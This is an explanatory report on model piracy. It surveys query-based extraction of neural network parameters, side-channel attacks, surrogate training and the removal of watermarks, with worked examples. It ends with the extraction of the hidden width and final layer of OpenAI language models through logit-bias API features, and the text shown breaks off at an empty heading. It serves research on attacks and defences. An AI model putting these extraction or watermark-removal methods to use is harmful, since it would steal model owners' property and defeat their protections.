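# Model piracy: how full-parameter copies of protected neural networks are obtained, and what this means for watermarks

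## What is a pirated copy of a neural network?

Model piracy means obtaining a copy of a trained neural network without its owner's permission. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results together with one more number, its bias, and puts the sum through a fixed function. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them over many passes through a set of examples until the outputs are mostly right. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, their types and sizes, how they connect, and which fixed functions they use. Someone who has both the architecture and the parameters can run the network on their own machine, but neither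 is enough alone.

Most owners of valuable networks keep them on a server and let customers use them through an API, an interface that accepts queries and returns answers. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) drew the distinction the field still uses between white-box models, which users can download in a form that runs locally, and black-box models, which users can only query. Some black-box services return only a label, such as "stop sign", while others add confidence values, the probabilities the network assigns to each possible label. In work on watermarks, white-box access means that someone can see the parameters.

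A stolen model is cheap because the thief skips nearly everything the owner paid for. The owner collected and labelled data, bought computing time, and usually trained several worse networks before settling on an architecture. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists savings on computing and data collection among the thief's motives. These savings can be very large. For logistic regression, a simple statistical model with one weight per input feature, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to recover the whole model, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices of the time. The number of queries depended only on the number of features, so it would have been the same however much data the owner had trained on.

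Owners who expect theft can add a watermark, a secret mark in the network's parameters or in its answers to secret inputs, that lets them recognise a copy later. In some watermarking papers, "piracy attack" means a false claim of ownership, in which an attacker plants their own watermark in someone else's model or invents one for it. In this report, piracy always means copying, and the false claim is called a forging attack, or ambiguity attack.

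### Three grades of copy

"Copy" can mean at least three things, and much of the confusion about stolen models comes from running them together.

An exact copy has the same parameters as the original, as when someone takes the parameter file from a server. A functionally equivalent copy gives the same outputs as the original on every input, exactly or within a stated error, but its parameters may be different. A surrogate is a new network trained on the original's outputs to imitate it, so its parameters come from the pirate's own training run.

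Surrogates also differ in what they imitate. Jagielski and colleagues separate accuracy, which is how well the extracted model does the task, from fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the victim, mistakes included. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on up to 20% of them if their mistakes don't overlap. A pirate who wants a free traffic-sign reader cares about accuracy, while one who wants to study the victim's mistakes needs fidelity.

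Anyone who holds any of the three can read and change every parameter of the network, so "full access to the parameters" does not by itself show whose they are.

A copy can be functionally equivalent to the original without being exact because of network symmetries, which are changes to the parameters that leave every output the same. Two kinds are common, reordering and rescaling. The neurons in a layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes only the layout of the file. Rescaling applies to neurons that use the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. For any positive number *c*, ReLU(*cz*) = *c* · ReLU(*z*), so multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by *c* and dividing its outgoing weights by *c* leaves the network's output unchanged.

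Take a network with one input *x* and two hidden ReLU neurons:

*f*(*x*) = 3 · ReLU(2*x* + 1) + 5 · ReLU(−*x* + 4)

| Version | First neuron (weight in, bias, weight out) | Second neuron | *f*(1) | *f*(−2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1, 3 | −1, 4, 5 | 24 | 30 |
| Reordered | −1, 4, 5 | 2, 1, 3 | 24 | 30 |
| First neuron rescaled by 10 | 20, 10, 0.3 | −1, 4, 5 | 24 | 30 |

The three versions also give the same output for every other *x*. A layer with 64 neurons has 64! orderings, about 10⁸⁹, and each ReLU neuron can also take any positive scale.

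The three rows of the table give the same output for every input, so no query can distinguish them. An attacker who sees only outputs can at best obtain a functionally equivalent copy of a network like this one, and would need another source of information to learn which version the owner has stored. Logistic regression has no hidden neurons to reorder or rescale, which is why Tramèr and colleagues could solve for its actual coefficients. The limit on queries matters for any watermark stored in particular numbers at particular positions, because a copy can behave exactly like the original and still have none of those numbers where the owner expects them.

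### The pirate that watermark designers assume

Research on watermarks tends to assume that the model has already been stolen. Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023) state this assumption clearly, and in a fairly typical form, in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, a USENIX Security paper about defeating nine published watermarking schemes. Their adversary already has an illegal copy of the watermarked model, with full access to its parameters. They write that the pirate can get this copy through "algorithmic attacks" or through "system attacks exploiting software/hardware vulnerabilities". They give two citations for each route, then move on to what the pirate does next.

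The pirate next tries to remove the watermark, and Yan and colleagues describe four limits on the attempt. The first is loss of usefulness. The pirate wants to profit from the model, so removing the watermark must not make it noticeably worse. Pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero, tends to fail this requirement because it must remove so many weights to erase a white-box watermark that the model is no longer worth having. The second limit is computation, which must stay well below what training requires, and Yan and colleagues suppose that the pirate would rather not train at all. The third is data. The training set is usually the owner's private asset, and they count even the need for a public data set from the same field as a burden. The fourth is knowledge of how the owner embedded the watermark and will read it back. Yan and colleagues assume the pirate has none until the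 owner brings a claim.

An attack is stronger if it succeeds with less of any of these resources, so assuming that the pirate has few of them sets a harder test for somebody trying to break watermarks. Yan and colleagues say that their attack, which hides the watermark among added neurons that don't affect the output, needs no data, training or knowledge of the scheme and doesn't reduce accuracy, though *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (2026) reports restoring the watermarks afterwards. The same assumption would be risky for somebody designing a watermark, because methods get published and a pirate may well know the method and lack only the owner's secret key.

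The limit on computing makes sense because a pirate with the data, hardware and skill to train an equally good network from scratch can do that instead, and the resulting model will carry no watermark and expose them to no claim of theft. If removing the watermark from a stolen model costs as much as training a new one, the theft has saved nothing. A watermark can therefore deter this kind of pirate without being indestructible, as long as removing it costs more than replacing the model.

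The argument treats one good model as a fair substitute for another, but some thieves want a particular model. Tramèr and colleagues mention attackers who extract a spam or fraud filter to find inputs that will evade it, and others who hope to learn something about the private data behind the model. A newly trained model of the same quality would be much less useful to them. But these thieves don't plan to sell or publish what they took, and probably care little whether it carries a watermark. Watermarks are meant to catch commercial pirates, and for them the comparison with retraining seems right.

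### What the four citations recovered

The sentence on how the pirate obtained the model cites four papers, two for "algorithmic attacks" and two for system attacks. All four attacks are real and produced results, but it helps to check what each attacker had at the end.

The first is the work of Tramèr and colleagues, who sent queries to a model, treated each answer as an equation in the unknown parameters, and solved the equations. They used a separate search method to extract decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no tests. On Amazon's and BigML's services they extracted logistic regressions and trees that matched the targets on every input tested, using between 650 and 4,013 queries. They had trained these targets in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's models. Their neural networks were small, with one hidden layer of 20 neurons. The one they describe in most detail had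 2,225 unknown parameters, and after 11,125 queries the extracted version agreed with it on more than 99.9% of inputs, which is close to functional equivalence. The networks in the watermarking literature are much larger. ResNet18, one of the image classifiers on which Yan and colleagues tested their attack, has about 11 million parameters, some five thousand times as many.

The second citation is to *CloudLeak* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which does attack large networks behind commercial APIs, but only to build surrogates. Yu and colleagues took a public network already trained on general images, froze its early layers, and retrained the last few on the victim's answers to specially chosen pictures. Against a traffic-sign classifier they had set up on Microsoft's service, 2,150 queries costing $2.15 gave them a model with 76.05% accuracy, compared with the victim's 77.93%. They also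 attacked the service companies' own models, including Clarifai's detector of offensive images, where they reached 91.60% against the victim's 92.10% for $1.80. This is a cheap way to get a working classifier, but it recovers none of the victim's parameters, and the attackers did not need to know the victim's architecture. Yu and colleagues also remark that earlier extraction attacks need queries in proportion to the number of parameters, which they consider impractical for networks with millions. That is a fair objection to Yan and colleagues' use of the first citation.

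The third citation, on the system side, is to *Cache Telepathy* by Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018), which appeared at USENIX Security in 2020. (Mengjia Yan is not the Yan of the watermark paper.) Their attacker runs a program on the same processor chip as the victim's network and times the program's own memory accesses. The timings show when the victim uses the routine for multiplying matrices and how many blocks each multiplication takes. From this the attacker works out the sizes of the matrices, and so the number and widths of the layers. In the 2018 version, this cut the possible architectures for one network from more than 10³⁵ to 16. The timings don't reveal the parameters, because a matrix takes up the same number of blocks whatever numbers it holds. Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas present the recovered architecture as a starting point for other attacks that go after the weights.

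The fourth is *Neural Network Stealing via Meltdown*, by Hoyong Jeong, Dohyun Ryu and Junbeom Hur. Meltdown is a flaw in many processors, made public in 2018, that let one program read memory belonging to another. The same three researchers describe the method in a patent, *Method for Extracting Artificial Neural Network by Using Meltdown Vulnerability*. The attacker locates the memory of the process that runs the network, reads it, finds the network object, and extracts the "structure" of the model. The patent's abstract does not claim that the method extracts weights. Of the four routes, this still looks like the best candidate for an exact copy, because a running network has to keep its parameters in memory, and an attacker who can read that memory could in principle read them too. That does not show that anyone has correctly read a few million parameters through a processor flaw.

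So the four citations support a weaker claim than the sentence they follow makes. Together they show near-perfect copies of very small models, cheap imitations of large ones, and the recovery of architectures. They were typical of their time, at least on the hardware side, since *DeepSteal* (2021) describes most earlier hardware attacks as having found architectures but not weights. The introduction to the watermark paper also mentions a more promising study, *Hermes Attack* (2021), whose subtitle refers to stealing models with "lossless inference accuracy", but the sentence about piracy does not cite it.

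None of this refutes what Yan and colleagues found about watermarks. Their result describes what a pirate who has a full-parameter copy can do to the mark inside it. It holds however the pirate got the copy, and someone who stole the file itself would meet the condition better than any of the four attacks. But a designer would be wrong to assume that every pirate has such a copy. Someone who trained a surrogate for two dollars has no need to scrub the owner's weights, because the surrogate never contained them, and a watermark in those weights will not catch that person. The threat an owner faces depends on what grade of copy each route delivers, from networks of what size, and at what cost. The least demanding route requires only an account with the service and the patience to send queries.

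## Can a model's parameters be calculated from its answers?

For logistic regression the answer is yes, and the arithmetic is short. The model multiplies each of its *d* input features by a weight, adds the products and a bias to get a total *t*, and turns that total into a probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)). A customer who sees *p* can undo the last step, because *t* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Each answer therefore gives a linear equation:

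*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The attacker chose the *x*s, so the only unknowns are the *d* weights and the bias. Solving for them takes *d* + 1 queries, as long as no equation follows from the others. The attacker can start with the all-zero input, which gives the bias directly, and then use inputs with a single 1 in them. Suppose a model with two features returns 0.622 for (0, 0), 0.924 for (1, 0) and 0.378 for (0, 1). The log-odds are about 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5, so the bias is 0.5, and subtracting it from the other two values gives weights of 2 and −1. Tramèr and colleagues used this method, and their average of 41 queries corresponds to 40 weights and a bias.

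A hidden layer makes this harder. A ReLU neuron either passes its total on or blocks it, and the attacker doesn't know which neurons are on for a given query, so they don't know which equation to write down. But when a neuron switches on, the output responds differently to the input, and the attacker can calculate the neuron's weights from that change.

### Reading weights from the kinks

If a ReLU network has one input and one output, its graph consists of straight segments. The slope changes only where some neuron's total is exactly zero, a place that researchers call a critical point and that shows up on the graph as a kink. Take a secret network that computes

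*f*(*x*) = 2 · ReLU(3*x* − 6) − ReLU(*x* + 1)

and an attacker who knows only that it has two hidden neurons. Pairs of nearby queries give the slope at any point. It is 0 on the far left, −1 in the middle and 5 on the right.

Jagielski and colleagues locate the kinks by extending the straight segments from both ends of a range, calculating where they would cross, and querying that point. At *x* = 0 the segment is −*x* − 1, and at *x* = 4 it is 5*x* − 13. These lines cross at *x* = 2, where both equal −3, and *f*(2) is indeed −3. If *f*(2) had been different, the range would have held more than one kink and the attacker would have split it. The same calculation between −5 and 0 finds the other kink at −1. This method locates a kink precisely with a handful of queries, whereas a plain binary search needs more queries for every extra digit of precision.

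The slope changes by −1 at the first kink and by +6 at the second. Only one neuron changes state at each kink, so the whole change in slope comes from that neuron and equals its outgoing weight times the absolute value of its incoming weight. A change of 6 could be 2 · 3 or 6 · 1. No query can distinguish these because of the rescaling symmetry, so the attacker sets the incoming weight to 1.

The attacker still has to work out the sign, meaning whether each neuron switches on to the right of its kink or to the left. The four possibilities predict different slopes on the far left:

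| Neuron with its kink at −1 is on to the | Neuron with its kink at 2 is on to the | Slope on the far left |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0 |
| left | right | 1 |
| right | left | −6 |
| left | left | −5 |

The measured slope there is 0, so both neurons switch on to the right. The output on the far left is also 0, which rules out an added constant. The attacker has recovered

6 · ReLU(*x* − 2) − ReLU(*x* + 1)

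which is the same function with different weights. Where the owner's file has 3, −6 and 2 for one of the neurons, the copy has 1, −2 and 6. The ratio of that neuron's bias to its incoming weight is −2 in both.

Real networks have many inputs. A classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, takes 784 pixel values. Once the attacker has an input *x*\* at which one neuron sits at its kink, they nudge pixel *i* up and down by a small amount *ε* and combine three answers:

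*f*(*x*\* + *ε* in pixel *i*) + *f*(*x*\* − *ε* in pixel *i*) − 2*f*(*x*\*) = *ε* · *a* · |*w*ᵢ|

Here *a* is the unknown factor that links the neuron to the output. The other neurons cancel out because they behave linearly over such a small step. Dividing the result for pixel *i* by the result for pixel 1 removes *a* and leaves the ratio of the two weights. Nudging both pixels together shows whether their weights have the same sign, because the effects add up if they do and partly cancel if they don't. The bias can be calculated from the weights because the neuron's total at *x*\* is zero.

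That leaves one overall sign per neuron to find. Jagielski and colleagues find it by moving the input in a direction that changes only that neuron's total. The output doesn't change on the side where the neuron is off. Such a direction exists only if the layer has no more neurons than inputs. Once the hidden layer is known, the attacker can solve for the last layer, which is linear, much as for logistic regression.

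### Peeling off the layers

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended this to deeper networks in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). They treated the network as a kind of cipher whose secret key is its parameters, and the attacker as a codebreaker who may choose the messages. After recovering the first layer, the attacker can calculate its output for any query, and can then attack the second layer as if it were the first. The attacker repeats this until only the final linear layer remains.

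This is difficult partly because the attacker can't directly see which layer a kink came from. Carlini and colleagues sort the kinks by measuring weights at each one as if it came from the layer under attack. Kinks from the same neuron in that layer should give matching weight ratios, while kinks from deeper neurons should give inconsistent ones, which the attacker discards. About half the neurons in the previous layer are off at any given input, so each kink reveals only some of a neuron's weights, and the attacker has to merge several partial measurements.

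Rounding errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer becomes 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can be enough to ruin the third, so the attack refines each layer before moving on. The worst problem was finding the neurons' signs. When a layer was too wide for the sign test above, the attack had to try all 2ⁿ combinations of signs for its *n* neurons.

The same paper defined the measure of success that most later work uses. Two networks *f* and *g* are (*ε*, *δ*)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs *S* if, for an input *x* drawn from *S*,

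Pr[ |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≤ *ε* ] ≥ 1 − *δ*

*ε* is the error allowed in the output, and *δ* is the share of inputs for which the error may exceed *ε*. If *δ* is 0, the bound holds everywhere in *S*.

This is much stricter than asking whether two networks choose the same label. Jagielski and colleagues extracted digit classifiers with about 100,000 parameters that gave the same label as the victim on 99.98% of test images. But when Carlini and colleagues ran that method on a network of about this size, the worst-case error in the output was about 34. Their own attack reduced it to roughly 3 × 10⁻⁸ in under an hour.

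The cause was that about one in 10,000 of the earlier attack's slope measurements went wrong. Each error gave a neuron the wrong bias, which affected every output that depended on that neuron. Jagielski and colleagues repaired much of the damage by keeping the extracted first layer and training the rest on the victim's answers. In their worst case, this raised agreement on labels from 80% to 99.75%. With the repair, they could copy networks of 400,000 parameters with 99.31% agreement, using 4.8 million queries. These larger copies are very good imitations, but they are not strictly functionally equivalent.

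### From three hidden layers to eight

The deepest network in the 2020 experiments had three hidden layers and 1,110 parameters. The exponential search for signs looked like the obstacle to going further. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) removed most of that search. Its main technique, the "neuron wiggle", makes a small change to the input that moves the target neuron's total by some amount Δ, but moves each of the others in a layer of *n* neurons by only about Δ/√*n*. The output tends to change more when the target neuron is on, because the movement passes through it. The attacker compares the output changes on the two sides of many kinks and takes a vote. The time needed grows as a power of the number of neurons instead of exponentially.

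They demonstrated it on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters. The network classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The new techniques took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer.

Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that the experiments behind this result started from the correct unsigned weights and recovered only the signs. Recovering the unsigned weights turned out to be the hard step. Foerster and colleagues (2024), whose results Liu and colleagues use for comparison, attacked a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons. They spent more than 36 hours on the fourth layer and found 6 of its 16 neurons.

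Liu and colleagues traced the failure to two mistakes in the 2020 method. The attacker controls the input to a deep layer only through the layers before it. If only two neurons are on in an early layer, everything later depends on two numbers, and no amount of querying near that kink can determine three separate weights. In one network, only about 6% of the kinks in the fourth layer gave equations with a unique solution. Combining kinks of the same neuron from different regions, each of which rules out some candidate weights, made at least 90% of the kinks usable.

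The other mistake was to assume that kinks from deeper layers are never consistent with one another. They are consistent when the neurons in between have the same on/off pattern, and the old method then accepted a neuron that wasn't in the layer. The new attack checks whether each candidate's boundary bends in places where the layers recovered so far would not bend it. It also combines the neuron wiggle with an older system of equations, so it doesn't need exhaustive search to settle doubtful signs.

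The result was the first complete extraction of networks with eight hidden layers. The table compares it with the earlier attacks that recovered a whole network from raw outputs.

| Attack | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Quality of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 | about 100,000 | 1.2 million | same label on 99.98% of test images |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1 | 100,480 | 3 million | error at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
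| Carlini and colleagues | 3 | 1,110 | 230,000 | error at most about 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Liu and colleagues, digits | 8 | about 6,800 | 300 million | relative error at most 0.003% on 75% of inputs |
| Liu and colleagues, photographs | 8 | about 25,000 | 930 million | relative error at most 0.04% on 74% of inputs |

The two deep extractions took under two hours and just under 20 hours on a desktop processor. Liu and colleagues recovered 99.7% and 99.9% of the weights that affect the output, but about a quarter of the inputs still depend on a weight they missed. Most of the weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to extract, so the overall percentage is high even though recovery was less complete in deeper layers. In the digit network, the share recovered in the fifth layer was 85%. With 16 neurons per layer instead of eight, the full attack stopped at the seventh layer because too much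 rounding error had accumulated.

Query fees, not computing time, are the main expense. Yu and colleagues paid Microsoft a tenth of a cent per query. At that price, the 3 million queries for the shallow network would cost about $3,000, and the 930 million for the deep one about $930,000, which is more than any thief would pay for 25,000 parameters.

No attack of this kind is guaranteed to work on every network. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some networks with 3*k* neurons need about *p*^*k* queries, where *p* is the number of values each input can take. For ordinary image files *p* is 256, so a network of 30 neurons could require 256¹⁰ queries, or about 10²⁴. Such a network outputs zero almost everywhere, and the attacker has to find by chance the tiny region where it doesn't. Efficient attacks therefore rely on the target not being one of these networks, and they work in practice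 because training doesn't normally produce them.

### When the service returns only a label

If the example network reported only whether *f*(*x*) is positive, the attacker would learn only that the answer changes at *x* = 2.6 and could not detect either kink. Labels reveal more when a network has more than one input, because the boundary between two labels is then a line or a surface that bends where a neuron switches.

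In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) presented the first attack that uses only a model's output labels and in theory yields a functionally equivalent copy. They report that extracting a network of 100,000 parameters takes several hours on a single processor core. But the method works only on a limited range of networks, and its running time grows exponentially.

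In 2025 Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues published an attack that they argued needs only polynomial time. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels and searches between them for a point on the boundary. The attacker then follows the boundary in a straight line until it bends, and measures its direction on both sides of the bend. Two bends caused by the same first-layer neuron lie on one flat surface, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives the neuron's weights up to scale. The attacker then determines the sign and moves on to the next layer, as before.

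Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute the claim about running time. The 2025 attack has to detect every neuron switching, and some neurons almost never do. Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks, with most layers 256 neurons wide, on pictures of digits and clothing. In each layer they looked for the neuron that was hardest to switch on and the one hardest to switch off. The chance of seeing either one switch fell exponentially with depth. The number of bends the attack found for a neuron was roughly proportional to how often the neuron switched, so the work needed to find the rarest bends must rise exponentially too.

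A neuron that is always off contributes nothing, so it does no harm to the copy. One that is always on feeds into every later calculation, but an attacker who has never seen it switch cannot recover its weights this way. Ito and colleagues ran a test with one always-on neuron missing from the ninth layer. As they added more bends, the errors in the tenth layer levelled off above zero.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Recovering every neuron may take exponential work, and it is impossible if a neuron truly never switches. But a pirate would be content with a copy that fails on one input in a billion. Ito and colleagues propose getting one by recovering the combined effect of the always-on neurons from the layer after them. The copy is then correct as long as those neurons stay on. So their objection holds against the 2025 algorithm as published, at least for deep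 networks, but probably not against label-only extraction in general.

The demonstration of the 2025 attack also left out the time needed to work out which bends belong to the same neuron. This step compares every bend with every other, and its inventors expected it to take weeks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a weight vector from each bend separately and then checks which vectors are nearly parallel. For 2,000 bends this took about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the older method.

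That makes experiments without inside help possible, though the results are still modest. On a network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, Chen and colleagues recovered the unsigned weights of the first layer in a few minutes. The second layer took 4.2 hours and 1.8 billion queries. They stopped in the third layer after 26 of its 64 neurons and 4.9 billion queries. For a larger network, with 3,072 inputs and layers of 256 neurons, they found the bends using the victim's internal gradients, which a real attacker could not see.

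Chen and colleagues also used their attack on LeNet-5, a digit reader from the 1990s. It is a convolutional network, the usual type for images, in which a layer slides one small grid of weights across the whole picture. Because the neurons in such a layer share their weights, bends from different neurons all give information about the same few numbers. The attack recovered the network's two convolutional layers, which have about 2,550 weights, from labels alone. It took 12.7 hours and 2.1 billion queries, which would cost about $2 million at the price above.

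### How realistic are the assumptions?

Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture, can submit any numbers as input, and sees the raw output. They also assume that the network is fully connected (every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before), uses ReLU activations, and computes in 64-bit arithmetic. They expected later work to relax most of these assumptions, and some of it has.

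It is still standard to assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture, as both Liu and colleagues and Ito and colleagues do. This is probably the least troubling assumption, because most deployed networks follow a few published designs, and attacks such as *Cache Telepathy* can reveal the layer sizes when the attacker shares a processor with the victim.

These two groups also assume that the attacker can submit any input, which is a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues searched a region that extends 1,000 units from zero in every direction, although attackers and owners usually scale pixel values to lie between 0 and 1. A service can reject anything outside the normal range. This might not hurt the attacker much, because a neuron that never switches within the permitted range behaves there like a fixed linear term, which the final layer can absorb. The step size matters more, because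 an ordinary image file stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. The smallest possible change is therefore 1/255 of the range, and the attacks rely on far smaller ones.

Limited precision causes similar trouble, because extraction depends on small differences between nearly equal numbers and deployed networks often compute with 32 or 16 bits. In the example network, the slope changes by 6 at the kink at 2. With a step of 0.001, the calculated change is 7.8 if the service rounds its outputs to 16-bit numbers, but right to about three decimal places with 32-bit outputs. A larger step would fix the problem in this small network, but in a large one other neurons would switch within the step.

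In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) tested how well an attacker can recover a neuron's weights at lower precision. They used all of the network's outputs, whereas earlier attacks used one. When a neuron switches on or off, the slope of every output changes by some multiple of the same weight vector, so a network with ten outputs gives ten noisy readings of that vector from one query. Combining the readings improved the recovered weights, especially at 32 bits. Some further refinements could make the results worse at lower precision, because the test for whether a step had crossed a switching point became unreliable. The work improves the recovery of single neurons, and Abad and colleagues do not present it as a complete attack at low precision.

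Researchers have made the most progress on removing the need for raw outputs. The previous experiments show that labels can be enough, but probabilities are much better. A classifier usually turns its raw outputs *y* into probabilities *q* by a formula that lets an attacker recover the differences between the outputs, since *y*₁ − *y*₂ = ln(*q*₁/*q*₂). Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) used this in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* to run a raw-output attack on services that return probabilities. For two of their three test networks, the probabilities of the top two labels were enough.

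The same work extends the attack from ReLU to PReLU networks. A PReLU neuron multiplies a negative total by a learned slope instead of blocking it, so the attackers can no longer look for the side on which the output stays still. Instead, they compare how strongly the neuron affects the output on each side of its kink. The stronger side is the positive one as long as the slope is between 0 and 1, and the ratio of the two effects gives the slope. The largest network that Chen and colleagues extracted this way had 47,221 parameters and one hidden layer, and took 4.5 million queries. Their method for reading weights fails when a layer is much wider than the one before it. In networks with two hidden layers and 784 inputs, the step that refines precision often failed for some neurons, whether the network used PReLU or ReLU.

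In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) illustrate how hard it still is to copy larger networks. They studied networks that use Leaky ReLU, which passes on a small fixed share of a negative total. They let their attack see the victim's gradients, hidden values and parameters, then trained the copies further on the victim's labels. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the copies agreed with the originals 56% and 58% of the time. This is better than guessing among the ten classes, which would give about 10%, and better than a surrogate trained in the ordinary way, but it is far from functional equivalence.

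Attacks have also recovered the parameters of convolutional layers. The label-only attack on LeNet-5 recovered two, and a separate attack using raw outputs recovered the same two with about 160 million queries in 42 hours. Attacks still cannot recover most other common components. Carlini and colleagues call piecewise linearity the one assumption that is fundamental to their method, because a network built from smooth functions has no kinks to find. Experiments have also dropped only one or two assumptions at a time. The label-only attack on LeNet-5, for instance, does not show whether an attack would work on a service that accepts only valid image files and computes in 16 bits.

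The largest near-perfect copies made by any of these attacks have about 100,000 parameters, a size Carlini and colleagues reached in 2020. Later attacks work on deeper networks and on more kinds of network and output. ResNet18, the image classifier that Yan and colleagues used in their watermark experiments, is about 110 times larger than those copies. Carlini and colleagues used about 30 queries per parameter to copy a network with one hidden layer, while Liu and colleagues used around 40,000 per parameter for eight-layer networks. At the second rate, copying ResNet18 would take about 400 billion queries and cost about $400 million. This estimate is crude because nobody knows how the rate changes for a network of that shape, and better algorithms could lower it a great deal. But the cost would have to fall by several orders of magnitude before extraction became cheaper than training a new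 ResNet18. The largest language models are thousands of times larger than ResNet18, and query attacks on them have targeted single layers.

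## How much of a large language model can be taken through its API?

The layer-by-layer attacks on small networks don't work on a commercial language model. Size, precision and unfamiliar components are obstacles, and Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) point out another in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*: such a model accepts text instead of freely chosen numbers. So stealing a language model through its API usually means either recovering one part of it exactly or training a new model to imitate it. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on copying models that grade other models' answers, calls these component extraction and functionality extraction.

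### The final layer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token that could come next it computes a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The scores come from the model's last layer. The rest of the model boils the prompt down to a hidden vector *g*, a list of *h* numbers, and the last layer multiplies it by a matrix *W* that has one row for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary:

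*z* = *Wg*

The vocabulary has many more entries than the hidden vector. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, *l* is 32,000 and *h* is 4,096, so the 32,000 scores in each answer depend on only 4,096 numbers.

A toy model has four tokens, hidden vectors of two numbers, and a matrix *W* with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1).

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
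| B | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| C | (5, 5) | 5, 5, 10, 5 |

The scores for C are twice those for A plus those for B. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the scores for A and B, because the hidden vector has only two numbers to vary. A customer who collects many answers and finds only two independent ones has learned that *h* is 2. Mathematicians call the number of independent answers the rank.

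Rounding errors obscure the count in a real model, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard method that measures how much the answers vary in each independent direction. The singular values fall sharply after the *h*-th. For five of the six open models tested, whose widths are public, the estimate was exact or off by one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model uses only 757 dimensions.

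The same answers nearly reveal *W*. If the attacker writes the scores for A and B side by side as columns, the result is *WG*, where *G* is a 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the two secret hidden vectors. Linear algebra alone can't separate *W* from *G*, because a model with *WG* as its last layer and *G*⁻¹*g* in place of each hidden vector *g* would give the same scores. This is a network symmetry like the rescaling of ReLU neurons, but it allows a wider range of changes.

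Commercial APIs did not return every token's score. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers steer the output by adding a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. A large bias moved four unlikely tokens into the top five, alongside the token that was normally most likely. The attackers could then subtract the bias to calculate four score differences from one query.

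OpenAI gave permission for the experiment and confirmed the widths afterwards.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

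Carlini and colleagues extracted the full matrix only from ada and babbage, and later deleted both copies. After they fitted the unknown *G*, the entries they had extracted differed from OpenAI's by less than 0.001 on average. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) independently described the same leak and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo.

OpenAI has since retired the three older models, and both OpenAI and Google have changed their APIs to block these attacks or make them more expensive. Withholding probabilities alone would not have been enough, because Carlini and colleagues could also recover scores by changing the biases and seeing which token the model output, though this took 3.7 queries per score instead of a quarter of a query. In 2025, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta wrote in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that OpenAI's APIs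 still let customers work out the log-probability of any token through the bias setting.

The final layer is a small share of the model. In LLaMA 7B it has 32,000 × 4,096 parameters, or about 131 million, which is 2% of the total. In LLaMA 65B the share is only 0.4%, because the rest of the model grows faster than this layer. The attacker gets even less than these shares suggest, since the unknown *G* for the smaller model has nearly 17 million entries. The layer is also useless by itself, because its inputs are hidden vectors that only the rest of the model can compute. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it. The model's width was probably the more useful discovery, since companies kept it secret and it gives a rough idea of a model's size.

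### Attempts to go further

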